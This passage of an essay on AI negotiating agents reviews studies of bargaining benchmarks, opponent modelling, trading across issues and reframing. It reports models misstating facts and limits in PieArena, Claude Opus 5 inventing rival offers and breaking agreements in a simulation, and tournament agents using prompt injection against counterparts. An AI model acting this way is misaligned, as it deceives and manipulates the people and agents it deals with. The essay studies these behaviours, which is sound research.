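Top Talent is more informative, because students and GPT-5 each played both roles and had seven issues to settle. The students had just received coaching on this type of negotiation, and GPT-5 had scaffolding. In a balanced sample of 40 deals, the students took 53.8% of the surplus, which was not significantly different from half. No students negotiated Top Talent with each other, so it is unknown whether two students would have created more or less joint surplus than a student and GPT-5.

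The students were not experienced negotiators either. In Main Street, only one of 89 reported having negotiated professionally, although 25 did not answer the question. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how GPT-5 fares against people who have taken a course than of how it would fare against an experienced buyer.

*Understanding Economic Tradeoffs Between Human and AI Agents in Bargaining Games* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues) compared 216 people with language models and with Bayesian agents, which are statistical programs that revise their estimates as evidence comes in. The people and language models earned similar totals but bargained differently. Payoffs alone would not show this difference, so a baseline should also include how often an agent concedes, rejects offers and misstates facts.

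### How often the models lied

*PieArena* used a second language model as a judge to measure misstatements. The judge received both sides' private instructions and the full transcript, and treated only the instructions as fact. It counted a lie when a negotiator invented a fact and used it as leverage, misstated its own private information (such as its BATNA or budget), or misstated a rule of the case. Opinions, vague remarks such as "budget is tight" and errors in calculating one's own payoff did not count.

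The lie rate is the number of lies divided by the number of messages, so Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 39.9% means about 40 lies per 100 messages, though some messages may have contained more than one. The rate was 33.9% for GPT-5.2, 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 11.3% for Grok 4 and 5.8% for Grok 3 mini. These figures come from negotiations between different models without scaffolding, and combine results from Top Talent, Z-lab and Twisted Tree.

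Playing a recruiter in Top Talent, Gemini 3 Pro claimed that the company's lawyers prohibited a temporary posting to another city, although its instructions allowed one. Playing a contractor in Twisted Tree, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called $8,875 its "absolute bottom line", although its instructions set the minimum at $7,000. The first lie could destroy value by removing an option both sides might have wanted. The second mainly affects how the two sides divide the value, unless it ends the talks.

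Many models lied more when only the price was open. The small reasoning model o4-mini-high's lying rate rose from 6.4% in the cases with several issues to 46.8% in Twisted Tree, where only the price was open. *PieArena* suggests that a price offers little to check, so negotiators rely on stories about costs and outside offers. But Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 47.9% with several issues to 24.0% with price alone, so giving an agent more to trade does not reliably make it more honest.

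Some of the judge's decisions are debatable. It flagged a recruiter who called a location "non-negotiable" when other locations were possible, which many people would consider an ordinary bargaining stance. It also flagged a candidate who said an offer was $21,000 below the market midpoint when it was about $6,000 below, which could have been a mistake. A judge cannot easily tell an error from an attempt to deceive, so the rates are more useful for comparing models under the same judge than for measuring intent.

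The extra lies were associated with only a small gain. Across 3,270 deals with several issues, a model that told one more lie per message than its counterpart got, on average, 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. Real differences in lying were much smaller. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 differed by 0.41 lies per message in these cases, which would correspond to about 1.3 percentage points. The association was statistically clear but does not prove that lying caused the gain. Each model's lie rate is worth recording before a developer trains it, because training might raise or lower the rate.

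### Warm and dominant instructions

The same model can also behave quite differently under different instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) studied this through a competition run from MIT, in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents held over 180,000 negotiations. In the final round, one scenario concerned only the price of a chair, while a rental contract and a job contract each involved several issues.

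The language model GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing a non-judgmental understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance meant being assertive and pressing one's own interests. An agent could score high on both. The researchers then estimated how each rating related to results, first across all negotiations and then only across those that ended in a deal.

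| Relationship | All negotiations | Deals only |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth and value created, several issues | Higher | No significant difference |
| Warmth and own points, several issues | Higher | Lower |
| Dominance and own points, several issues | No significant difference | Higher |
| Dominance and value claimed, price only | Higher | Higher |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. Suppose a warm agent closes 90 of 100 negotiations and earns 30 points per deal, while a colder one closes 60 and earns 40 per deal. The warm agent averages 27 points per negotiation and the colder one 24. Dominant agents won more in the deals they reached but ended more of their talks in impasse.

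The important result for integrative bargaining is that warm agents' deals created no more value than other agents' deals. Warm agents asked more questions, and questions were associated with more deals and more value, but there is no sign that their questions led to better trades. An agent trained to be friendlier could raise its average joint surplus just by avoiding impasse, without getting any better at logrolling or bridging.

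These findings are correlational, because participants chose their own wording and those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other respects. Two of the agents fit the pattern. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release on the version published in PNAS, describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" whose creator told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Counterparts often walked away, so it also struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to extract as much value as possible. It did well at closing deals, claiming value, creating value and leaving a good impression. Its warmth was a tactic, which is a reason not to treat a friendly tone as evidence of good intentions.

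NegoMate won overall partly because its creator had it reason step by step before writing to the counterpart. It analysed its role and objectives, worked out how important each issue was and set the thresholds at which it would walk away. This resembles the planning step in *PieArena*, but it starts from the agent's own payoffs, whereas the notes in *PieArena* track the counterpart's behaviour. The competition also rewarded tactics with no equivalent in human bargaining. Some agents used prompt injection, writing messages to try to override the other model's instructions. A high score in an open tournament may therefore be partly due to tactics that no principal should want.

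### Stronger models and supply contracts

The effect of a model's general capability is easier to see when every agent has the same instructions. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Each contract set a quantity of goods and a total payment. A badly chosen quantity reduced the total profit, while the payment only divided it, so the negotiations were about more than price. The buyer had private information about demand, which the seller had to infer from offers and messages.

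The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. The providers' strongest models averaged 98.9% of that surplus and their weakest tier 91.0%. Even the weakest tier did well, but the task was well defined because the instructions disclosed the payoff formulas and the probabilities of different demand levels. The agents therefore did not have to discover what kinds of thing the other side valued.

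The weakest models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. A developer could catch such contracts with a script that calculates the profit before the agent signs, and should add this check before attributing any improvement to training.

The agents were also slow, averaging 2.98 rounds, whereas perfectly rational bargainers in the same game would need 1.25. When Liang and Xu reduced the value of a deal for each round of delay, the extra rounds used up 21% to 34% of the possible surplus. They present this as a stress test rather than an estimate of actual losses from delay, and software can exchange several messages quickly. The strongest models took slightly more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) but found better contracts, perhaps because they used rejected proposals to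 search for improvements.

Capability explained much less about who got the surplus. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's strongest model was the weakest seller against strong models from the other two providers. Among models from the same provider, though, stronger ones tended to get a larger share. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports the same pattern for prices alone in an Anthropic experiment, where sellers represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got better prices than those represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

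Each agent's prompt stated how much the agent should mind delay, and this instruction affected the division even more than the provider did. Differences in the instruction accounted for 90% of the variation in the division that the design could explain. A developer who compares an agent before and after training should therefore keep the prompt identical, including any hint about patience, because the effect of a change in wording could be mistaken for an effect of training.

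### Newer models and missing preferences

The newest models in *PieArena* date from late 2025, and tests of later models do not show steady improvement on its best scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview achieved 67% of the largest possible joint surplus in AgenticPay, while Gemini 3 Pro achieved 95% in SnyderMed. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, and even the weakest model in SnyderMed reached 75%, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. A score from one scenario therefore cannot serve as the baseline for another, and a developer should run the untrained model on the same scenarios as the trained one.

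The available evidence on models from mid-2026 concerns prices and conduct. In a vending-machine simulation by the testing firm Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 finished with more money on average than any earlier model when it ran a business alone. Inc. Russia reports that it invented cheaper offers from rival suppliers to bring prices down. In a version with competing businesses, it broke 11 agreements with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. The models knew they were in a simulation, and the researchers regard the results as individual observations rather than a reliable ranking. Still, the results give no reason to expect that more capable models will bargain honestly by default.

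Yale has also announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement did not name the models or the winner, so it does not yet help establish a baseline.

The staged tests also include a description of what the agent's principal values, which the agent would have to find out in real use. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each had a short chat with Claude about their reading tastes, and agents then traded books for them. An agent's ranking of the books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. The agents traded well, but the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

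## Learning each side's priorities and trading across issues

To trade across issues, an agent first has to know which ones matter most to its own principal. In the staged job offer, the payoff tables give it this information. The firm cares four times as much about the start date as about location, and the reverse is true for the candidate. A real firm has no such table, so its agent has to build one from what people tell it.

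### Asking the principal

Anthropic calls the 61% match between agents' and principals' book rankings in its Project Swap surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. Even so, an agent choosing between two of the ten books would pick the wrong one about four times in ten.

An agent that is skilled at trading can still hurt its principal if it misunderstands the principal's priorities. For example, if the firm's agent wrongly believes that office work matters more to the firm than the start date, it will offer a late start in exchange for office work, a trade that leaves the firm worse off than no deal.

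In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the forerunner of Project Swap, Claude interviewed people about their items, their asking prices and their preferred negotiating style. A negotiation over several issues also requires questions about trade-offs, but people find it hard to rank complete packages. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, 2026) gives the example of a district with 50 schools, where families must condense test scores, arts, class size, distance and more into a single ranking. Families can more easily say how much each attribute matters to them. A program can then score each school by multiplying these weights by the school's ratings and adding the results.

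The same sum works for contracts, but the importance of the start date depends on which dates are possible. If the latest start were two days after the earliest, the date would hardly matter. So rather than ask "How important is the start date?", the agent could ask the firm to imagine a late start and a fully remote employee, then ask which it would change first and how much more that change is worth than changing the other. The firm would change the start date first and value that change four times as much as the change in location, so the weights are 0.8 for the date and 0.2 for location.

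A weighted sum misrepresents a side's preferences when issues interact. The firm might be happy with remote work from someone who starts after the busy period, but not from someone who has to learn the job during it. No single weight for location is then correct, so the agent has to ask about location and start date together.

### Reading the counterpart's offers

The negotiator's dilemma gives the counterpart good reason not to answer such questions. The counterpart's offers still contain some information. In *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, Hindriks and Tykhonov put the typical length of a negotiation at 5 to 30 moves and note that each offer reveals little. An agent therefore needs some assumptions about how people make offers.

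The simplest assumption is that a party holds firm on what matters most to it. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) describes methods that count how often each option appears in the counterpart's past offers. An agent can similarly estimate the weights of issues by counting how often the counterpart leaves each issue unchanged from one offer to the next. Suppose the candidate opens with a late start and remote work, then offers a halfway start and remote work, and then repeats that offer. The candidate left location unchanged twice and the start date unchanged once, so the estimated weights are 2/3 for location and 1/3 for the date. The true weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the estimate ranks the two issues correctly.

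Counting can mislead if an issue stays the same only because nobody has raised it or because both sides want the same outcome. It works best for issues with a few distinct options, since a price may never repeat.

The other common method is Bayesian updating. The agent starts with several hypotheses about the counterpart's priorities and gives each a probability. After every offer, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that fit the offer well and lowers that of the others. Hindriks and Tykhonov use every possible ranking of the issues as a hypothesis and turn ranks into weights with the formula

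weight = 2 × rank / (n × (n + 1))

where n is the number of issues and the most important issue has rank n. With two issues, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. They also assume that the counterpart opens with its favourite deal, worth 1 to it, and gives up about 0.05 with each new offer. If v is what an offer is worth to the counterpart under a hypothesis and e is what it should be worth at that point in the talks, the hypothesis fits the offer in proportion to

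exp(−(v − e)² / 2σ²)

where σ expresses how unsure the agent is about the counterpart's pace. The fit is 1 when v equals e and falls as they move apart.

In the job offer, the firm's agent can assume that the candidate likes late starts and remote work, and infer only which matters more. The opening offer doesn't help distinguish the two hypotheses, because it is worth 1 under both. The second offer is more useful. With σ set to 0.2, the update is as follows.

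| | Location matters most | Start date matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the second offer | 50% | 50% |
| Value of a halfway start with remote work (v) | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Expected value of the second offer (e) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fit | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Probability after the second offer | 70% | 30% |
| Probability after the candidate repeats the offer | 81% | 19% |

The agent gets the 70% by multiplying each fit by the earlier probability and dividing by the total, which here equals 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.37). The offer makes it more likely that location matters more than the start date, because giving up half of the start date is a small concession only if the date matters less.

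The result depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.1, the second offer alone would raise the probability to 97%, which could easily be overconfident. A candidate who cares most about the start date might give way on it because the firm keeps pressing, or might hold out for remote work as a bluff. The agent would see the same offers as from a candidate who cares most about remote work, and would reach the same conclusion.

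The number of hypotheses also grows quickly with the number of issues. Seven issues have 5,040 possible rankings. If the agent must also learn whether the counterpart prefers low, high or middling values on each issue, the number of combinations rises to about 11 million, so Hindriks and Tykhonov use an approximation for larger problems. A language model can also learn from the conversation itself. For example, a job candidate who mentions a two-hour commute may reveal more about how much location matters to them than several rounds of offers would.

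### Making the trade

Many early negotiating programs could only concede, so each new offer was worth less to their own side than the one before. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002), in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, gave such programs a second kind of move. The agent considers all the deals worth as much to its own side as its last offer and proposes the one most similar to the counterpart's last offer. The new offer may be much better for the counterpart without being worse for the agent.

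In the job offer, suppose the start can be up to eight weeks late, the candidate can work remotely up to five days a week, and the points for each issue are spread evenly across its range. For each week of delay, the firm loses 5 points and the candidate gains 1.25. For each remote day, the firm loses 2 points and the candidate gains 8. The firm has offered a two-week delay with no remote days, which is worth 40 points to it. The candidate has asked for a four-week delay and five remote days. The table shows how far each package is from the candidate's request, as a fraction of the possible range on each issue.

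| Package | Firm's points | Distance on start date | Distance on location | Total distance | Candidate's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks late, no remote days | 40 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 week late, 2.5 remote days | 40 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 21.25 |
| No delay, 5 remote days | 40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 40 |

The firm's agent cannot see the last column. It offers the third package because that is closest to the candidate's request, and the candidate's payoff rises from 2.5 to 40 points without lowering the firm's payoff. This approach resembles Dean Pruitt's advice to hold to one's aspirations while looking for a way to meet the other side's. If the candidate still refuses, the agent can lower its own target to, say, 35 points and search again among the deals worth that much to the firm.

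The method uses similarity as a proxy for the counterpart's preferences, so it works better if the agent weights each issue by its importance to the counterpart. In this example, an agent that gave the start date more than four times the weight of location would judge its original offer closest and never find the trade. In *Learning an opponent's preferences to make effective multi-issue negotiation tradeoffs*, Coehoorn and Jennings combined the two steps by having the agent learn these weights during the negotiation. Faratin and colleagues accept that their search is a rule of thumb that can miss better deals, but it is fast because its running time grows only in proportion to the number of issues.

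### Offering several packages at once

The agent can offer the counterpart all the packages that are equally good for the agent and ask which one it likes best, instead of guessing. Max Bazerman recommends this technique to managers, and the job offer example shows what the agent can learn from it.

Suppose the firm offers all three packages in the table and the candidate prefers the third to the first. This candidate values five remote days more than a two-week delay, while the firm values them equally because both packages give it 40 points. The candidate must therefore care more about location, relative to the start date, than the firm does, and this difference is enough for logrolling.

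An agent that knew only how the candidate ranked the issues could have missed this. Suppose a late start is worth 30 points to a different candidate and remote work is worth 20. Both sides now rank the start date first, but they can still trade, because this candidate would also choose the third package, worth 20 points to them, over the first, worth 7.5. An agent should therefore look for a difference in relative weights, which can exist even when both sides rank the issues in the same order.

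A choice between packages is also harder to fake than a statement about priorities, because the firm can accept the choice as final, and a candidate who pretended to prefer the first package might end up with it. But the offer also reveals something about the firm's priorities. If the candidate guesses that the packages are equally good for the firm, they can work out that a week's delay is as bad for the firm as two and a half remote days, though they still do not learn its BATNA.

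### Knowing the priorities without using them

An accurate picture of the counterpart is useful only if it leads to better deals. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2016), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, survey ways to measure whether such a picture is successful. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), another review, notes that researchers often measure the change in the agent's performance, since improving it is usually the goal. A language model's accuracy about its counterpart does not always match its performance in the negotiation.

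In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate the sale of a car. Each contract had ten terms, including price, delivery, model, interior and warranty, and each agent received random private weights for how much each term mattered to it. In some negotiations, an agent also received a summary of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The summary came with advice to demand something in return for every concession and to leave the other side just enough to accept. The main experiment used the model Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations in each condition. In the results below, a score of 0 is a party's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract.

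| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer gained 0.069 with Qwen. The seller lost 0.044, which is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of the gain one would expect from better information. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070.

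The agents had noticed the information. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to read the private reasoning that each agent wrote before its message. An agent received credit if it named one of the counterpart's five most heavily weighted features and got the direction right. Informed buyers scored above 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, and informed sellers improved more slowly. These agents were partly repeating their instructions. Uninformed agents scored well below them but still above chance, which is better evidence that the models can infer priorities.

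Each time an agent revised its offer, Cosentino and colleagues checked whether it had moved towards what it thought the counterpart wanted, and whether it had also improved the terms that mattered most to itself. When agents made concessions towards what they thought the counterpart wanted, their average gain on their own priorities was typically near zero or negative. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

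A single turn provides limited evidence about trading across issues, because a party that opens high has to give ground eventually and may have been compensated a turn earlier. The final contracts provide stronger evidence. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice 63% to 91% of the time. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got practically the same price as sellers who got their choice, with an average difference of less than $1,000. Across 123 sedan deals, the first price proposed predicted the final price far better than how much either side cared about price.

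In a second experiment with Qwen, informing both sides reduced the average distance between their deals and the Pareto frontier from 0.084 to 0.053. The agents used what they knew to find more efficient contracts, but they were bad at getting their own principal a share of the improvement.

### What could close the gap

In the same experiment, making the agents plan their trades did not bring deals closer to the frontier when both sides were informed. Cosentino and colleagues required both agents to name a term to concede and a term to demand in return before every offer. The distance from the frontier was about the same with the plan (0.058) as without it (0.053), and the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%. The rise may be chance, since talks with no information and no plan failed 13% of the time in one experiment and 5% in the other.

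One exchange shows why the plans did not help. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance on the old car. The seller then offered free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's cancelled the buyer's, and neither agent had planned what to do after a refusal. The notes and plans in *PieArena* improved many models' deals but did not reduce failures overall, so better-organised messages seem to have limited value in both studies. Anthropic also re-ran each Project Swap trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

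Cosentino and colleagues suggest better models of how a counterpart will respond, an explicit search through sequences of offers, and training on whole negotiations instead of single messages. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent (Extended Abstract)* (2019) describes an older agent that already uses such a search. The agent estimates what the counterpart values and predicts its next offer. It then simulates many possible continuations of the talks and chooses its own next offer by scoring the outcomes for both sides. This technique, Monte Carlo tree search, takes into account the counterpart's possible replies, which the trade plans left out.

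A developer could combine the two approaches. The language model would read the conversation and estimate the counterpart's weights, and a conventional program would look for the best package. In the original job offer, the program would only have to compare nine contracts. It could also stop the agent from offering a concession that gets nothing in return. This would help less when the parties invent new terms, because the program has no values for them.

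Stronger models may need less help. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 both date from 2025, and GPT-5's valid SnyderMed deals came close to the maximum surplus without any planning step. But GPT-5 negotiated with a copy of itself, so the result does not show whether it can use knowledge of a different counterpart to get a better deal for its principal.

### The risk of disclosing priorities

An agent that could do so would also be better at exploiting a counterpart. The informed sellers in the car experiment were told to leave the buyer with as little as possible, but the buyers did better anyway. The buyers were protected because the sellers lacked skill, and they would lose that protection if training succeeded.

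People can still gain by misreporting their priorities when a neutral algorithm handles the problem. Aldridge proposes a method that collects people's weights and matches them with suitable options, but gives an example in which someone benefits from reporting false weights. Aldridge also cites Zhou's proof that no exact mechanism of this kind can be efficient, truthful and symmetric at once.

The job offer shows why a party in direct talks should keep its BATNA private even if it reveals its priorities. Suppose the firm knows that the candidate wants remote work above all. It could demand an early start and concede only a hybrid week, which would give it 45 points instead of the 40 it gets from the logroll. If the firm also knows that the candidate's other offer is worth 15 points, the demand is fairly safe, because the candidate would still get 20. Otherwise, the firm has to consider that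 the candidate may walk away, leaving the firm with its own BATNA of 15. It would risk losing 25 points to gain 5, which is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 83%. The candidate's agent can therefore say early that location matters most, which is enough for a trade, and keep the value of the other offer private.

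## Adding options and reframing the counterpart's interests

The logroll in the job offer gives the firm an early start and the candidate remote work, and neither side has to know why the other wants what it gets. But suppose the firm's agent asks why the candidate wants remote work, and the candidate answers that a parent needs care on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and remote work was the only location option on the list that guaranteed being at home on both days.

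The firm can now offer an option that was not on the list, in which the candidate works at home every Tuesday and Thursday and comes to the office on the other three days. The candidate values this as much as remote work, at 40 points. The firm values it at 8 points, compared with 10 for full office work and nothing for remote work, because colleagues can plan the newcomer's training around three fixed days.

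| Contract | Firm | Candidate | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early start, remote | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Early start, two fixed home days | 48 | 40 | 58 |
| One week late, two fixed home days | 43 | 41.25 | 54.25 |

The logroll was the best of the nine original contracts. Once the home days are available, it is no longer on the Pareto frontier, because the firm can gain 8 points without the candidate losing any. Dean Pruitt would have called the new arrangement "bridging."

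The candidate's answer made the improvement possible, but with an early start the firm gets all of the gain. The last contract in the table uses the finer scale for start dates, on which each week of delay takes 5 points from the firm and gives the candidate 1.25. It loses a little of the surplus but leaves both sides better off than the logroll. A candidate's agent could propose something like this in the same message that explains about the parent. The explanation may also make the candidate less credible, because the firm learns that two days would have been enough when the candidate was demanding five.

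### Goals and the deals that serve them

A simple formula shows where the extra points come from:

payoff = the sum, over all of a party's goals, of (value of the goal × degree to which the deal serves it)

The degree runs from 0 to 1. Caring for the parent is worth 40 to the candidate, and having the newcomer among colleagues is worth 10 to the firm.

| Location | Serves the parent's care | Serves time with colleagues | Candidate's points | Firm's points |
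|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Hybrid, firm picks the days | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| Remote | 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Two fixed home days | 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 8 |

The ordinary hybrid week scores only 0.5 for care because the firm's choice of home days matches the parent's days half the time.

Payoff tables in staged negotiations usually list only the points, which are the products of the two factors. An agent that knows only that remote work is worth 40 points to its counterpart cannot work out what two fixed days at home would be worth. It needs to know the counterpart's goal and have some idea of what would serve it. It needs the same knowledge of its own principal's goals to value new options for its own side.

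### Four meanings of "reframing"

Researchers and practitioners use "reframing" for at least four different moves, which the formula helps to tell apart. The table adds a fifth, changing what a party wants, for contrast.

| Move | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a position to a goal | The firm asks why the candidate wants remote work | What the firm knows about the candidate's goals |
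| Adding an option | The firm proposes two fixed home days | The set of possible deals |
| Correcting a belief | The firm shows that its managers respect home days | The candidate's estimate of how well a deal serves a goal |
| Moving the reference point | The firm compares its offer with the candidate's other job offer instead of with the deal the candidate hoped for | Whether the candidate feels the offer as a gain or a loss |
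| Changing what the party wants | The firm persuades the candidate that a career matters more than caring for the parent | The value of the goal |

Tracing a position to a goal creates value only if it helps the agent find a better option, and the information it gives the agent may be incomplete. Suppose the candidate also has a long commute, and that only 25 of the 40 points for remote work come from the parent's care, with the other 15 coming from the commute. Two home days out of five save two-fifths of the commute, worth 6 points, so the new arrangement is worth 25 + 6 = 31 points to the candidate. The firm's agent would think the change improved the deal without hurting the candidate, when the candidate would actually lose 9 points and the joint surplus would fall from 50 to 49. The agent can guard against this by offering the candidate a choice between remote work and the fixed home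 days.

Correcting a belief matters when a party underrates a good option that is already available. The candidate may have heard that managers call people in on their home days about half the time. The candidate would then value the fixed days at 20 points and prefer remote work. If the firm's records show that managers don't call people in on home days, the estimate rises to 40, which is what the option was worth all along. A false assurance would raise the estimate just as much, but the candidate would still get only 20 points. A higher estimate is therefore not evidence that the deal got better.

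If an agent changes what the other party wants, there is no longer a fixed standard for measuring the value it created. For example, the firm's agent might persuade the candidate to care about visibility in the office, now worth 30 points, and to stop worrying about the parent. An early start in the office was worth nothing to the candidate before the conversation and is now worth 30. Whether the agent created 30 points of value depends on whether the candidate's old or new goals are used, and the formula doesn't specify which to use.

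The line between a goal and a means is not always sharp, because goals form trees. The candidate may want to be at home so that the parent is safe and has company. If a day centre would provide both, an argument for the day centre lowers the value of being at home without changing the deeper goal. The argument corrects a belief at one level of the tree and changes a want at the level above it. A developer who wants to score reframing has to decide in advance at which level to list the goals, and then keep that list fixed.

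"Reframing" can also mean changing a message's tone while keeping its meaning. *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan, 2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite Reddit replies that disagreed with another user's comment so that they sounded more open to that user's view, for instance by hedging, expressing thanks or acknowledging a point. Readers found the rewritten replies more receptive than the originals. A negotiator who sounds receptive may get more answers to its questions, and warm agents did reach more deals in the MIT competition, but those deals contained no more value. A test of reframing therefore has to distinguish better options from kinder wording.

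### Gains, losses and holding out

Moving the reference point doesn't change any payoff, so it is less obvious why it should affect a negotiation. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers a reason. In their account, people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, and each further step away from that point matters less than the one before. So people tend to choose a sure thing when they see only gains and a gamble when they see only losses.

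Suppose the firm has proposed to split both issues, which gives the candidate 25 points. The candidate can accept, or hold out for the logroll, worth 40, and risk ending up with the other job offer, worth 15. A candidate who simply maximised expected points would hold out whenever the chance of success was above 40%.

Now assume that a gain or loss feels as large as the square root of its size. A candidate who starts from the other job offer sees the split as a gain of 10 and the logroll as a gain of 25. These feel like 3.16 and 5, so the candidate holds out only if the chance of success is above 63%. A candidate who had counted on the logroll sees the split as a loss of 15 and the other job offer as a loss of 25. These feel like 3.87 and 5, and holding out is attractive at any chance above 23%. (Kahneman and Tversky also thought that losses weigh more than equal gains. That makes no difference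 here, because each candidate sees either only gains or only losses.)

Kahneman and Tversky built the theory on people's choices between gambles, and the square root is an assumption, so these thresholds are predictions about bargaining, not measurements. They still point to a risk in training agents. If the firm's agent learns to describe every offer as a gain, the candidate will accept the split more readily and the deal rate will rise, even though the split leaves both sides 15 points worse off than the logroll. Both would have done better by following Pruitt's advice to hold to their aspirations.

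### A program that mediated labour disputes

Programs that reframe are much older than language models. Around 1990, Katia Sycara developed PERSUADER, a program that mediated simulated disputes between a company and a union by negotiating with each separately. Her paper *Problem Restructuring in Negotiation* (1991) starts from the observation that talks often stay deadlocked until someone changes the problem under discussion.

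To restructure a negotiation problem, PERSUADER reasoned about the parties' goals and how they related to one another, and drew on earlier negotiations. *Negotiation Planning* (Sycara, 1990) describes how the program combined past cases with multi-attribute utility theory, which scores a package by adding up what each term is worth to a party. A similar past dispute could suggest a settlement, and the scores would indicate how each side was likely to receive it. A reader's blog post, *Sycara (1991) Problem Restructuring in Negotiation* (2009), adds that the program encoded real-world experts' knowledge and that its parts included a search through a graph of goals, an assessment of the situation and persuasive argument.

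Argument was central to the design. In *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation*, Sycara (1990) argues that persuasion lies at the heart of negotiation and models how it changes negotiators' beliefs and behaviour. The 1991 paper refers to "manipulating the parties' utility estimates", or what each party thinks a settlement is worth.

Suppose a union rejects a settlement because wages rise too little. A mediator could look for the goal behind the wage demand and propose that the company pay for health insurance, which adds an option. The mediator could show that prices are rising more slowly than the union thinks, which corrects a belief. The mediator could also argue that members should care more about job security than about pay, which changes what the union wants. All three may raise the union's estimate of the settlement's value, but only the first two can leave the union better off by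 its original goals, and the second can do so only if the price figures are right. A program that keeps a single estimate for each party cannot distinguish these cases. A modern agent should therefore store goals, beliefs about what serves them, and the resulting estimates separately.

PERSUADER also had an advantage over an agent acting for one side, because as a mediator it talked to both parties and did not stand to gain any of the surplus. The firm's agent in the job offer has to get the candidate to talk about the parent even though the candidate knows the agent works for the firm.

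### Asking what the car is for

In *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation*, Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues (2010) gave this task to agents that each represent one side. In interest-based negotiation, agents exchange offers and information about their goals. In the paper's main example, a buyer wants to rent a car for four days and will pay at most $250, but the seller will not accept less than $300. If they exchange only offers, they cannot reach a deal.

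The seller instead asks what the car is for. The buyer wants to get to a conference in Sydney, and the seller replies that flying would be cheaper. The buyer, who had not known this, buys a $250 plane ticket. If the seller earns $100 on either a $400 rental or a $250 ticket, it gets its full profit without making a concession.

In the simulated version, each agent has a main goal, which it can break down into smaller goals and finally into resources, such as a car or a ticket. When several plans would reach a goal, the agent adds up the estimated cost of each plan's resources and chooses the cheapest. It knows what its own resources are worth but may misjudge the value of the other agent's.

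The agents have two procedures, bargaining and reframing. When they bargain, they fix the list of resources to exchange and negotiate only the payment. Each new offer is halfway between the agent's previous offer and the counterpart's, as the agent values them. An agent that has reached its limit repeats its last offer, and the talks fail when both have done so. When they reframe, one agent asks why the other wants a resource, the other names its goal, and the first proposes a cheaper plan for reaching that goal if it believes it has one. If it has none, it can ask what further goal that one serves. For example, the seller might find that the buyer is going to Sydney only to give a talk, and that a video link would do.

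The reframing procedure requires agents to reveal no private information except their goals. They never have to reveal the most they would pay or the least they would accept, which makes it less risky to be candid. In the car example, the buyer also does not have to trust the seller's claim about the price of the flight, because the seller offers to sell a ticket at that price.

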